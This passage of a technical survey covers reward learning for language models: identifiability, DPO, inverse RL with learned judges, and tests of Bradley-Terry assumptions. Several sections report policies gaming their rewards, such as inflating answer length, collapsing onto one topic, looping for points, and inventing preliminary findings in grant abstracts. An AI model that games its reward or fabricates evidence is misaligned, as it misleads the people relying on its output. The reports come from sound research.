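If demonstrations and comparisons are both choices, we can compare how much we learn about the reward from each. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts, Stuart Russell and colleagues, 2022) does this for unlimited data, assuming that people follow the model exactly and that the observer knows β.

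| Evidence | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|
| An optimal expert's policy | Any change that leaves the best actions the same |
| A Boltzmann-rational expert's policy | Shaping bonuses, and how an action's reward is split among its possible outcomes |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Shaping bonuses with the same potential in every starting state, and rewards for steps the agent can never reach |
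| Noisy comparisons of clips of any length | Only rewards for impossible steps |
| Error-free comparisons of clips of any length | At least the scale of the rewards, and in some environments everything but their order and which of them are zero |

Noisy comparisons of clips determine the reward most fully, including the constant that Thurstone had to choose arbitrarily. They can fix the constant because the theorem allows a single step to be compared with an empty clip, whose return is zero. If β is 1 and people prefer the step 73 per cent of the time, its reward must be about 1. Christiano and colleagues compared clips of equal length, so they couldn't have learned the constant this way. If β is unknown, the scale of the reward is also undetermined.

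If a judge compares outcomes without ever making a mistake, the answers reveal the order of the outcomes but not the size of the gaps between them. Suppose three outcomes are worth 0, 1 and 10 to one person, and 0, 1 and 1.5 to another. Without errors, both people give the same answer to every comparison between these outcomes. But if they can swap the middle outcome for a coin toss between the worst and the best, the first person should accept, since the toss is worth 5 on average, and the second should refuse, since it is worth 0.75. Error rates reveal this difference in the gaps, though only if errors follow the logistic curve. Skalse and colleagues stress that many other kinds of noise would not provide this information.

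Most of these ambiguities do no harm when finding the best policy in the same environment, but they are riskier in a new one. Suppose an action leads to A or B with equal probability. A reward of 4 for reaching A and −4 for reaching B averages zero, and so does the reverse, so an expert behaves identically under both. In a new environment where the action always leads to A, it earns 4 under the first reward and −4 under the second. Skalse and colleagues proved that wherever the new environment's probabilities differ, a reward learned from such an expert can take practically any value. Comparisons of outcomes would distinguish these two rewards, because the judge sees whether the agent reached A or B.

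### Reading a reward off the policy

RLHF fits a reward and then searches for the policy that is best for it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to do both at once, known as DPO. They start from the best policy under a KL penalty,

π(y|x) = ρ(y|x) e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where ρ is the original model, β is now the strength of the penalty, and Z(x) is the sum of ρ(y|x) e^(r(x, y)/β) over all possible answers y. A language model can write so many answers that calculating Z(x) is hopeless, so the formula seems to be of little practical use.

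But it can also be solved for the reward. Taking logarithms gives ln π(y|x) = ln ρ(y|x) + r(x, y)/β − ln Z(x), and therefore

r(x, y) = β ln( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) ) + β ln Z(x).

This is the reward for which π would be the best policy. The intractable term depends only on the prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt. Substituting the formula for both scores makes β ln Z(x) cancel, which leaves

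P(chosen preferred) = σ( β ln( π(chosen|x) / ρ(chosen|x) ) − β ln( π(rejected|x) / ρ(rejected|x) ) ).

The loss is minus the logarithm of this probability, as for an ordinary reward model. It depends only on probabilities that the two language models can calculate, so an engineer can train the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

Suppose β is 0.1, and training has made the preferred answer twice as likely as it was under the original model and the rejected answer half as likely. The difference is 0.1 × (ln 2 − ln ½) = 0.139, and σ(0.139) is 0.535, so the implied reward barely favours the preferred answer even though the policy has changed quite a lot. With β = 1, the same change would give 0.8. To reach 73 per cent with β = 0.1, the preferred answer would have to become about 148 times as likely and the rejected one about 1/148 as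 likely. A 100-token answer becomes 148 times as likely if each token becomes only about 5 per cent more likely.

Each training step raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to that of the rejected one, and does so more strongly when the implied reward ranks the two wrongly. The researchers found that the model could degenerate without this weighting. They also proved that the method can represent any reward a Bradley-Terry reward model could, apart from a constant for each prompt, which comparisons can't determine.

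Kalman in 1964 and Russell in 1998 posed the problem of finding the reward that makes a given policy optimal. In IRL, that policy is a human expert's, and the reward explains it. DPO instead solves for the reward implied by the policy of the model being trained, and training changes the policy until that reward explains the choices people made between answers.

The 2023 paper doesn't mention this connection. Its review of earlier work covers preference-based reinforcement learning but not IRL, although two of its authors knew IRL well. Chelsea Finn had led the work on guided cost learning, and Stefano Ermon had developed the adversarial imitation method with Ho.

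The experiments used models of up to 6 billion parameters. On Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61 per cent of the time, compared with 57 per cent for PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm. People preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58 per cent of the time. The evidence on chat was weaker, because the researchers could not get an existing PPO-trained model to outperform a base model without that training. They instead compared DPO with picking the best of 128 answers, and DPO did about as well or better.

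### Token by token

The original derivation treats a whole answer as one action, but a language model writes one token at a time. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) redoes the derivation with each token as an action and the text so far as the situation. The problem is then sequential again, like those IRL was built for, and this time the paper cites Ziebart and draws openly on maximum entropy IRL.

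In Ziebart's causal entropy model, the probability of an action is e^(Q − V), where Q is the value of the action and V the value of the situation. With a KL penalty of strength β, it becomes

π(a|s) = e^((Q(s, a) − V(s))/β), where Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + β ln ρ(a|s) + V(s′)

and s′ is the text after adding token a. A language model already works this way. It calculates a number called a logit for each possible next token, exponentiates the logits and divides by their total. Its logits can therefore serve as the Q-values of an optimal policy for some reward. This says little about what a given model is after, just as Kreindler and Jameson's theorem says little about a given pilot, because it holds for every language model, trained or not.

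Combining the two equations gives the reward that DPO implies for each token:

β ln( π(a|s) / ρ(a|s) ) = r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s).

The last two terms are a shaping bonus of the kind Ng, Harada and Russell described, with V as the potential and no discounting. DPO therefore learns the reward only up to shaping, which is as much as a noisy expert's behaviour would reveal. Over a whole answer, the bonuses add up to −V for the prompt. This sum is the same for both answers, so it drops out of the comparison, as Z(x) did.

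The shaping helps divide credit among tokens. Suppose an answer has two tokens with true rewards of 0 and 2, and V is 1 at the prompt, 3 after the first token and 0 at the end. Adding the change in V to each true reward gives implied rewards of 0 + (3 − 1) = 2 and 2 + (0 − 3) = −1. The first token gains credit because it made good endings possible, and the second loses credit because better endings were available.

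The researchers looked for such credit in a summarisation model with 2.8 billion parameters. They took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and changed the salary from $38,000 to $250,000 and the position from entry level to management. The implied rewards changed mainly at the false words, although the model had learned only from comparisons of whole summaries. This illustration is encouraging, but it rests on a few examples that the researchers inspected by eye.

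The analysis also explains why DPO often makes the preferred answers less likely. Averaged over the original model's answers, the implied reward equals −β times a KL divergence. This average starts at zero and must become negative once the policy changes. Engineers commonly train the original model to imitate the preferred answers first, so the probability of those answers falls. The loss doesn't prevent this, because it depends only on the difference between the two answers' implied rewards. If the preferred answer becomes half as likely and the rejected one an eighth as likely, the predicted preference is again 0.535.

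### Rewards from good answers alone

DPO and RLHF both need comparisons. Some researchers have instead gone back to inferring rewards from demonstrations, as Abbeel and Ng did, but now for language models. Two papers from 2026 report gains over plain imitation with policies of up to 32 billion parameters, though not on every task.

Sun and van der Schaar argue for trying inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) on language models. Text generation is a decision problem in which everything except the reward is known, since adding a token to a sentence has only one possible outcome. The model of the environment that early IRL needed is therefore already available. Imitation also has a theoretical weakness, because a small early mistake can lead the language model into text unlike its training data, where it makes more mistakes. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), a review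 of the mathematics, notes that the guarantees for imitation worsen with the square of the task's length.

Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, tested a method called PARED. Like Abbeel and Ng, they describe behaviour by a short list of features. The eight features include an answer's length, its mix of topics, and another language model's ratings of its helpfulness and harmlessness. A logistic classifier learns to use these features to tell demonstrations from the policy's answers. The reward is the logarithm of the classifier's output, and the researchers keep refitting the classifier as the policy changes.

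The table gives the share of comparisons that each trained model won against its own starting point, excluding ties. A third language model judged the comparisons.

| Model and demonstrations | Imitation only | PARED only | Imitation, then PARED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 3 billion parameters, 4,000 | 79.0% | 72.1% | 85.8% |
| Qwen, 3 billion parameters, 500 | 57.9% | 64.6% | 65.5% |
| Gemma, 4 billion parameters, 4,000 | 50.1% | 51.7% | 61.8% |
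| Qwen, other prompts, 4,000 | 56.1% | 71.7% | 66.6% |

PARED after imitation beat imitation alone in all four cases, so the demonstrations contained something that imitation had missed. Some of the gain may come from the helpfulness and harmlessness ratings, which the imitating model never saw. The researchers checked this by training directly on the average of the two ratings. Compared with PARED after imitation, this did worse on Qwen, scoring 73.8 per cent, but much better on Gemma, scoring 75.9 per cent. DPO after imitation reached 82.0 per cent on Qwen, and its margin of error overlaps with PARED's. GPT-5.1 wrote the demonstrations for most of the experiments and DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote them for the rest, so no human wrote them, despite the paper's title.

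The short list of features made one failure easy to diagnose. When the researchers stopped refitting the reward, the average answer from the model that had started with imitation grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, and its win rate was only 58.1 per cent. The classifier had learned that demonstrations tend to be longer, so the policy could raise its reward by producing longer answers. Removing length from the features solved the problem almost as well as refitting did. It also raised the win rate for PARED without imitation to 84.6 per cent, well above imitation alone.

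Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, replaced the short list of features with a language model. Their judge takes a question and an answer and estimates the probability that the answer came from the reference set rather than the policy. That probability is the policy's only reward. The method is close to Ho and Ermon's, except that the judge is not shown the working that leads to an answer, so the policy can develop its own reasoning. Three tasks had exact checkers, which the researchers used only to measure performance and to train a rival system.

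| Task | Imitation | Learned judge | Exact checker as reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying four-digit numbers | 0.5% | 94.9% | 93.8% |
| Writing code that combines numbers to reach a target | 44.9% | 87.8% | 85.8% |
| Working out a molecule's formula from its written structure | 94.5% | 81.6% | 67.9% |

The enormous gap in multiplication probably reflects the role of reasoning more than imitation in general. The reference answers are bare numbers, so a model that copies them learns to state a product without working it out. Imitation won on the molecules, where intermediate steps seem to matter less. On the coding task, small judges stalled or got worse, and only the largest judge, with 32 billion parameters, overtook the exact checker.

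The judge also had to keep learning. In another test, the researchers trained a policy to write abstracts of biomedical papers, using a fixed language model as the judge. The policy's reward rose steadily, but by the end 125 of 128 abstracts were about microplastics and Pacific oysters. When the judge kept training, nearly all the abstracts were biomedical and their subjects stayed varied.

The largest experiment paired a policy of 32 billion parameters with a judge of 235 billion. The policy had to write the abstract of a grant from the US National Institutes of Health, given only its title. Readers with biomedical training saw each result beside the real abstract and mistook the real one for the fake 55 per cent of the time, compared with 44 per cent before training and 21 to 37 per cent for abstracts by leading commercial models. These readers did not see abstracts from the imitation-trained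 model, but a panel of language models labelled the real abstract as the fake 4 per cent of the time with imitation and 35 per cent with the learned judge. The policy learned to be convincing, and as training went on, its abstracts began to cite made-up preliminary findings in support of their hypotheses, since it had only the title to work from.

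## 2022 to 2026: tests of the Bradley-Terry assumptions

Most reward models still use the Bradley-Terry formula to turn scores into choices. Anyone who uses it on clips or chatbot answers assumes that people judge a clip by the rewards inside it, that their preferences don't form cycles, that one score can represent a whole group's preferences, and that the logistic curve describes how often people pick the worse option. From 2022 onwards, researchers tested each of these assumptions. Some of the critics had earlier helped develop reward learning or inverse reinforcement learning (IRL).

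### Two steps the wrong way

Suppose every step costs a delivery van 1 point until it arrives. In one clip the van drives two steps towards its destination, and in another it drives two steps away. The rewards in both clips add up to −2, so the 2017 formula gives each an even chance of winning the comparison. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, expected most people to pick the van going the right way. (Two of them, W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone, had created TAMER.) They proposed that people judge a clip by its *regret*, the amount by which it falls short of the best possible behaviour. When actions have certain outcomes,

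regret = V\*(start) − (sum of rewards + V\*(end)),

where V\* is the return from acting optimally from that point on. If the van starts n steps away, V\*(start) is −n. Driving towards the destination has a regret of −n − (−2 − (n − 2)), or 0, and driving away has a regret of −n − (−2 − (n + 2)), or 4. The logistic function of the difference gives the first clip a 98 per cent chance of winning.

When luck affects the outcome, their full definition measures the quality of the decision instead. For example, buying a lottery ticket counts as a mistake even if the ticket wins and brings in a large reward.

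To test the idea, the researchers taught people a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 dollars, hitting a sheep cost 50, and each road surface had a small cost. After removing people who had misunderstood the game, they had 1,812 choices from 50 participants. The regret model predicted these choices better than the summed-reward model, but neither predicted them very well. The average loss was 0.57 for regret and 0.62 for summed reward, compared with 0.69 for random guessing. The models therefore gave people's actual choices typical probabilities of about 57 and 54 per cent.

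With small sets of comparisons, rewards fitted with the regret model also led to near-optimal driving more often than rewards fitted with the other model. With about 180 comparisons or more, rewards from both models always led to near-optimal driving.

Knox and colleagues also proved that unlimited comparisons by regret determine which policies are best, even if the judge never makes a mistake. Error-free comparisons of outcomes can't do this, as the earlier coin-toss example showed. Someone who judges by regret compares the decisions themselves, which reveals whether a gamble is worth taking.

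The regret model's weakness is that it needs judges to recognise the best behaviour when they see it. The researchers deliberately made the best route in their game hard to work out from most positions, so the game tested this weakness. Fitting a reward with the regret model is also harder, because V\* changes whenever the reward does.

### Changing the judges to suit the formula

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues told their contractors to ignore how the agent got into its situation, which nudged the contractors towards judging by summed reward. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues studied this kind of nudge directly and tried to make people's choices fit a chosen formula without changing what people wanted.

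When researchers showed people each clip's summed reward or regret, their choices followed that number more closely. This only shows that people can be influenced, because a developer who could calculate those numbers would already have the reward. Teaching people to calculate one of the numbers themselves also brought their choices closer to the formula. But a reward fitted to the choices of people taught to add up rewards performed comparatively poorly.

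The training also did not transfer reliably from the delivery game to a new game with a spaceship. People who had learned to add up rewards still tended to do so, but the preferences of those who had learned regret fit the regret model no better than those of untrained people, and this group reported more trouble concentrating. Rewording the question had a significant effect only for some formulas in some settings. Summed reward therefore seems easier to teach than regret, although it describes untrained people's preferences less well.

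### Why the wrong formula often works

If people really judge by regret, the success of the 2017 system needs explaining. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, worked out what a network learns when engineers assume summed reward and people go by regret. (Anca Dragan, who had co-written the cooperative IRL paper, was one of the authors.) For each step, the network learns minus the regret, which reinforcement learning researchers call the optimal advantage. When outcomes are certain, this is

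A\* = r + V\*(next situation) − V\*(current situation).

The last two terms are a shaping bonus, so using the advantage as a reward doesn't change the best policy. It also makes learning easier. In the delivery example, a step towards the destination has an advantage of 0 and a step away has an advantage of −2, so the van can choose the step with the highest advantage without planning.

A real network learns these values with errors, and a constant added to every value can't be detected by comparing clips of equal length. If the network adds 1.5 to everything, a step forward has a value of 1.5 and a step back has a value of -0.5. A van that treats these values as rewards can then gain a point per round trip by driving back and forth forever. Knox and colleagues ran 1,080 simulations to compare this use of the learned values with simply taking the highest-valued action. The two differed in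 only 75 runs. In 73 of those, the researchers could tell which would do better from whether the most rewarding loop had a positive total and whether the best policy ever finished the task. Adding clips that continue past the end of the task, with zero reward, reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

For chatbots, the choice between regret and summed reward makes little difference. Each clip is a single answer, and under either assumption the policy should give the answer with the highest score. Knox and colleagues argue that regret is the better interpretation of conversation because engineers then don't have to assume that nothing follows a reply. The language-model papers made that assumption without explaining why. The distinction will matter more if developers collect comparisons of whole conversations or long tasks.

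### Circles without a confused voter

Tversky had to design special gambles to get circular preferences from individuals, but a group can have them even when each member's preferences are consistent. Suppose a third of people rank three answers A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox of voting in 1785.

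Fitted Bradley-Terry scores must make each answer's expected wins equal its actual wins. Here each answer wins two thirds of its comparisons with one rival and one third with the other, for a total of 1 out of 2. Equal scores give the same total, ½ + ½ = 1. Every answer sometimes beats every other, so Ford's condition holds and no other fit is possible, apart from an added constant. The model therefore predicts an even split for pairs on which people divide two to one. Its average loss is 0.693, while a model that predicted the true proportions would have a loss of 0.637. A developer who looked only at the loss could easily miss the difference.

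As with Tversky's gambles, no other curve would help. Munos, Valko and colleagues therefore dropped the scores in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). They trained a *preference model*, which reads two answers together and estimates the probability that a person prefers the first. They then looked for a Nash equilibrium, a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. In Condorcet's circle, this policy gives each answer a third of the time. Christiano had suggested the same game in the essay on optimising with comparisons, and Kaufmann and colleagues credit Wang and colleagues with the first theoretical treatment, also in 2023. Bilal Piot, who had commented on drafts of the 2017 paper, co-wrote *Nash Learning*.

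Munos and colleagues use a similar cycle of preferences to argue that the equilibrium represents a divided population better. If one group is slightly smaller than the others, one answer gets a slightly higher score, and a policy that only maximises the score will always give that answer. When the group sizes change slightly, the equilibrium changes by about as much. The comparison is a little unfair to RLHF, because with a KL penalty such a small difference in score would barely move the policy from its starting point.

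Their main algorithm, Nash-MD, trains the policy against an opponent that blends the current policy with the original model. The policy and the opponent answer the same prompt, and the reward is the preference model's estimate of the chance that the policy's answer wins, again with a KL penalty. The researchers tested different blends on summaries of Reddit posts, using Google's PaLM 2 language model as the judge.

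| Weight of the original model in the opponent | Win rate against an RLHF-trained model |
|---|---|
| 0 (the policy plays itself) | 48.9% |
| 0.125 | 59.8% |
| 0.375 | 56.1% |
| 0.75 | 28.4% |
| 1 (only the original model) | 14.8% |

Training the policy only against the original model gives poor results, probably because the policy soon beats it easily and has little left to learn. Munos and colleagues say the experiment doesn't show that their approach is better than RLHF, since the two used different learned models and nobody had tuned the settings carefully. They also do not establish how often people's preferences form cycles in practice.

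Much of the later work concerns how to reach the equilibrium. A policy that keeps adapting to its current opponent can circle the equilibrium without settling. In *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025) address this by making a trial update, checking how answers would fare against the trial policy, and using the result to update the original policy. They proved that the final policy converges to the equilibrium of the game with a KL penalty at a faster rate than Munos and colleagues had shown for Nash-MD. Some other methods guarantee convergence only for the average of all the policies produced in training, which is of little use for language models because it would require storing and running hundreds of them.

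An average win rate can also fail to distinguish an answer that half of people love and half find dreadful from one that everyone finds acceptable. In *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026) therefore replaced the average with risk measures from mathematical finance, which can give extra weight to bad results. They report that their policies became safer with no statistically significant fall in win rate.

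### One score for a divided crowd

Circles are only one result of pooling people who disagree. In 2023, Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell showed that a reward model fitted to such pooled comparisons ranks answers by their Borda count, an old election rule that counts how many rivals each voter places below a candidate. Hadfield-Menell had been the lead author on cooperative IRL. The result follows from the matching of expected and actual wins. If people compare every pair equally often, the fitted scores satisfy

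Σⱼ σ(sᵢ − sⱼ) = Σⱼ P(i beats j)

for every answer i. (Both sums can include i itself, which adds one half to each side.) The left side is the same increasing function of the score for every answer, so the answer with the most wins gets the highest score.

A Bradley-Terry model fitted to pooled preferences can rank the majority's favourite second. Suppose 60 per cent of people rank three answers in the order A, B, C and 40 per cent rank them B, C, A. A beats each rival 60 per cent of the time, so its win rates add up to 1.2. B beats A 40 per cent of the time and C every time, so its win rates add up to 1.4. The fitted scores are 0 for A, 0.31 for B and −1.24 for C. The model therefore predicts that 58 per cent of people prefer B to A, although 60 per cent actually prefer A to B.

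B may well be the better choice, since nobody ranks it last. But the model would give the same scores however strongly either group felt, so B's higher score doesn't come from weighing the two groups' interests. The scores also depend on which answers are in the data, and without C, A would score higher than B. Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed estimating a range of scores for each answer, so that developers can detect disagreement when the range is wide.

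Pooling different people's preferences can even favour something that nobody likes. Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, simulated two people comparing cups of coffee, one who liked it iced and one who liked it hot. The data didn't record who had made each choice, and the model learned to serve lukewarm coffee. Similarly, when one simulated judge preferred short sentences and the other preferred long ones, the model wrote many more sentences of medium length. The researchers were able to separate the two coffee preferences without knowing who had made each choice, but the same technique failed on the sentences.

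In 2024, Luise Ge and colleagues judged reward learning by the standards of voting theory. One of the weakest is unanimity, which requires that if everyone prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer gets a higher score. They proved that Bradley-Terry and a broad family of similar methods can fail even this standard when the reward is a weighted sum of features.

Here is a small example of such a failure.

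| Answer | Accuracy | Formality |
|---|---|---|
| P | 1.00 | 0 |
| Q | 1.01 | 0 |
| R | 0 | 0.5 |
| S | 1.00 | 2 |

Everyone cares slightly about accuracy and a great deal about formality, but 60 per cent want more formality and 40 per cent want less. Everyone therefore prefers Q to P, and in every other pair the more formal answer wins 60 per cent of the time. The best-fitting Bradley-Terry weights are about 0.25 for formality and −0.17 for accuracy, so P scores higher than Q. This happens because R is much less formal than S but beats P just as often. With only two features, the model can fit R's success only by giving accuracy a negative weight.

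Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in a survey of RLHF for statisticians, describe reward models of this form, which compute a weighted sum of features taken from a language model. But there are thousands of these features, and training usually adjusts them too, so a real reward model has many other ways to fit the data. Ge and colleagues' proof shows that the method does not guarantee unanimity, but not how often reward models violate it.

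### When the data look certain

If A beats B every time, no finite gap between their scores is large enough for Bradley-Terry. In a taste test this was a nuisance. In RLHF it can disable the KL penalty, as Mohammad Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, including Piot and Munos, pointed out in 2023. Suppose the original model is equally likely to give either answer, and people prefer A with probability p. Under a penalty of strength β, the best policy has odds in favour of A of

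(p / (1 − p))^(1/β).

With β = 1, the odds are 4 to 1 when p is 80 per cent and 99 to 1 when it is 99 per cent. When p is 100 per cent, the odds are infinite however strong the penalty β is, so the policy never gives B again. Such data are common because labellers often judge a pair only once, and the response they prefer then has a win rate of 100 per cent.

Azar and colleagues made the penalty work again by maximising the probability of winning, which can't exceed 1, instead of its log-odds. In the same example with two answers, a unanimous preference then multiplies the odds by e^(1/(2β)), which is 1.6 for β = 1 and 148 for β = 0.1. Dumoulin and colleagues classify this method, identity preference optimization, as related to direct preference optimization but with a squared loss instead of a logistic one.

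A separate reward model gives some protection, because engineers usually stop training it long before the gap between any two rewards grows very large. Azar and colleagues suggested that RLHF benefits from this imperfect fit, and that direct preference optimization loses it by fitting the policy straight to the comparisons.

### If a judge's choices came from a distribution

Dumoulin and colleagues asked what a labeller would have to be like for the formula to hold exactly. In their account, the labeller has in mind a probability for every possible answer, p\*(y), and chooses between two answers in proportion to these probabilities. This is Luce's rule with probabilities as the strengths. The best-fitting reward is then

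r(y) = ln p\*(y) + a constant,

so fitting a reward model amounts to estimating the labeller's distribution. The result could serve directly as a policy, with no reinforcement learning.

This account leads to odd predictions for text. The probability of a sentence is the product of its words' probabilities, which makes long sentences very improbable. A 10-word sentence whose words each have a probability of 0.5 is about 27 times as probable as a 20-word sentence whose words each have a probability of 0.6. A labeller who followed Luce's rule would pick the shorter sentence 96 per cent of the time, although the longer one is more natural word for word.

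The same effect appeared in a language model trained only on long sentences. Used as a judge under Luce's rule, it preferred short sentences to long ones 97 per cent of the time. Adjusting the probabilities for length reduced this to 5 per cent. Real labellers tend to slightly prefer longer answers, so Luce's rule without that adjustment describes them poorly if the strengths are probabilities of this kind. Bradley-Terry allows the strengths to be anything, so this result doesn't refute it, but it does show that two people can use the same formula and disagree about what the scores mean.

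### Is the right order enough?

Hao Sun, Yunyi Shen and Jean-François Ton defended reward models in 2024 by arguing that if a developer generates many answers and keeps the one with the highest score, the scores only have to put the answers in the right order. The sizes of the gaps between scores don't matter, and neither does the exact curve relating those gaps to the probability that one answer is preferred. Bradley-Terry meets the ordering requirement, but so do other methods.

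The simplest alternative that Sun and colleagues tested is an ordinary classifier. It learns to predict whether an answer was "chosen" or "rejected" from that answer alone, without seeing the other answer in the pair. If people compared every pair of the earlier items A, B and C equally often, the items, with strengths in the ratio 6 : 1.5 : 1, would win 83, 40 and 27 per cent of their comparisons. A perfect classifier would learn these percentages. Converted to log-odds, they give the same order as the Bradley-Terry model but wider gaps, 1.98 instead of 1.39 between A and B, and 0.58 instead of 0.41 between B and C.

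Sun and colleagues compared the approaches in more than 12,000 experimental setups with six language models, varying the number of labels, their quality, and the pairing of answers. They concluded that Bradley-Terry is a sound choice but not a necessary one.

Their argument is a good response to doubts about the curve, at least when the developer only picks the best of several answers. Reinforcement learning needs more than the correct order, because it maximises the average score minus a KL penalty. Stretching the gaps between scores therefore changes the policy even if the order stays the same. The argument also assumes that a correct order exists. There is none in Condorcet's circle, and in a divided crowd the order depends on how one counts the votes.

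### Pairwise reward models among other rewards

Liu, Shi and Sun still describe the standard form of RLHF as fitting a reward model to pairwise comparisons and then applying reinforcement learning. They list feedback from AI judges and rewards from automatic checks as extensions. According to developers' own reports, these extensions had already replaced the standard form for much of their training by the end of 2025.

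The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1, released in January 2025, mainly with automatic checks of answers to mathematical and coding problems. It also fitted a reward model for helpfulness to pairs of answers that a language model, rather than people, had judged. The last stage of reinforcement learning had 1,700 steps, and DeepSeek used the preference rewards only in the final 400 because the policy tended to exploit them with longer training.

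Alibaba's May 2025 report on Qwen3 describes three kinds of reward. Fixed rules check answers where possible, a language model compares other answers with a reference answer, and a reward model fitted to human preferences scores answers to questions that have neither a rule nor a reference answer.

Some developers now also use written rubrics to judge answers. For Kimi K2, released in July 2025, Moonshot still used pairwise comparisons, but had the model compare its own answers using a list of written criteria. DeepSeek's December 2025 report on V3.2 describes a language model that grades answers to general requests against a separate rubric for each prompt.
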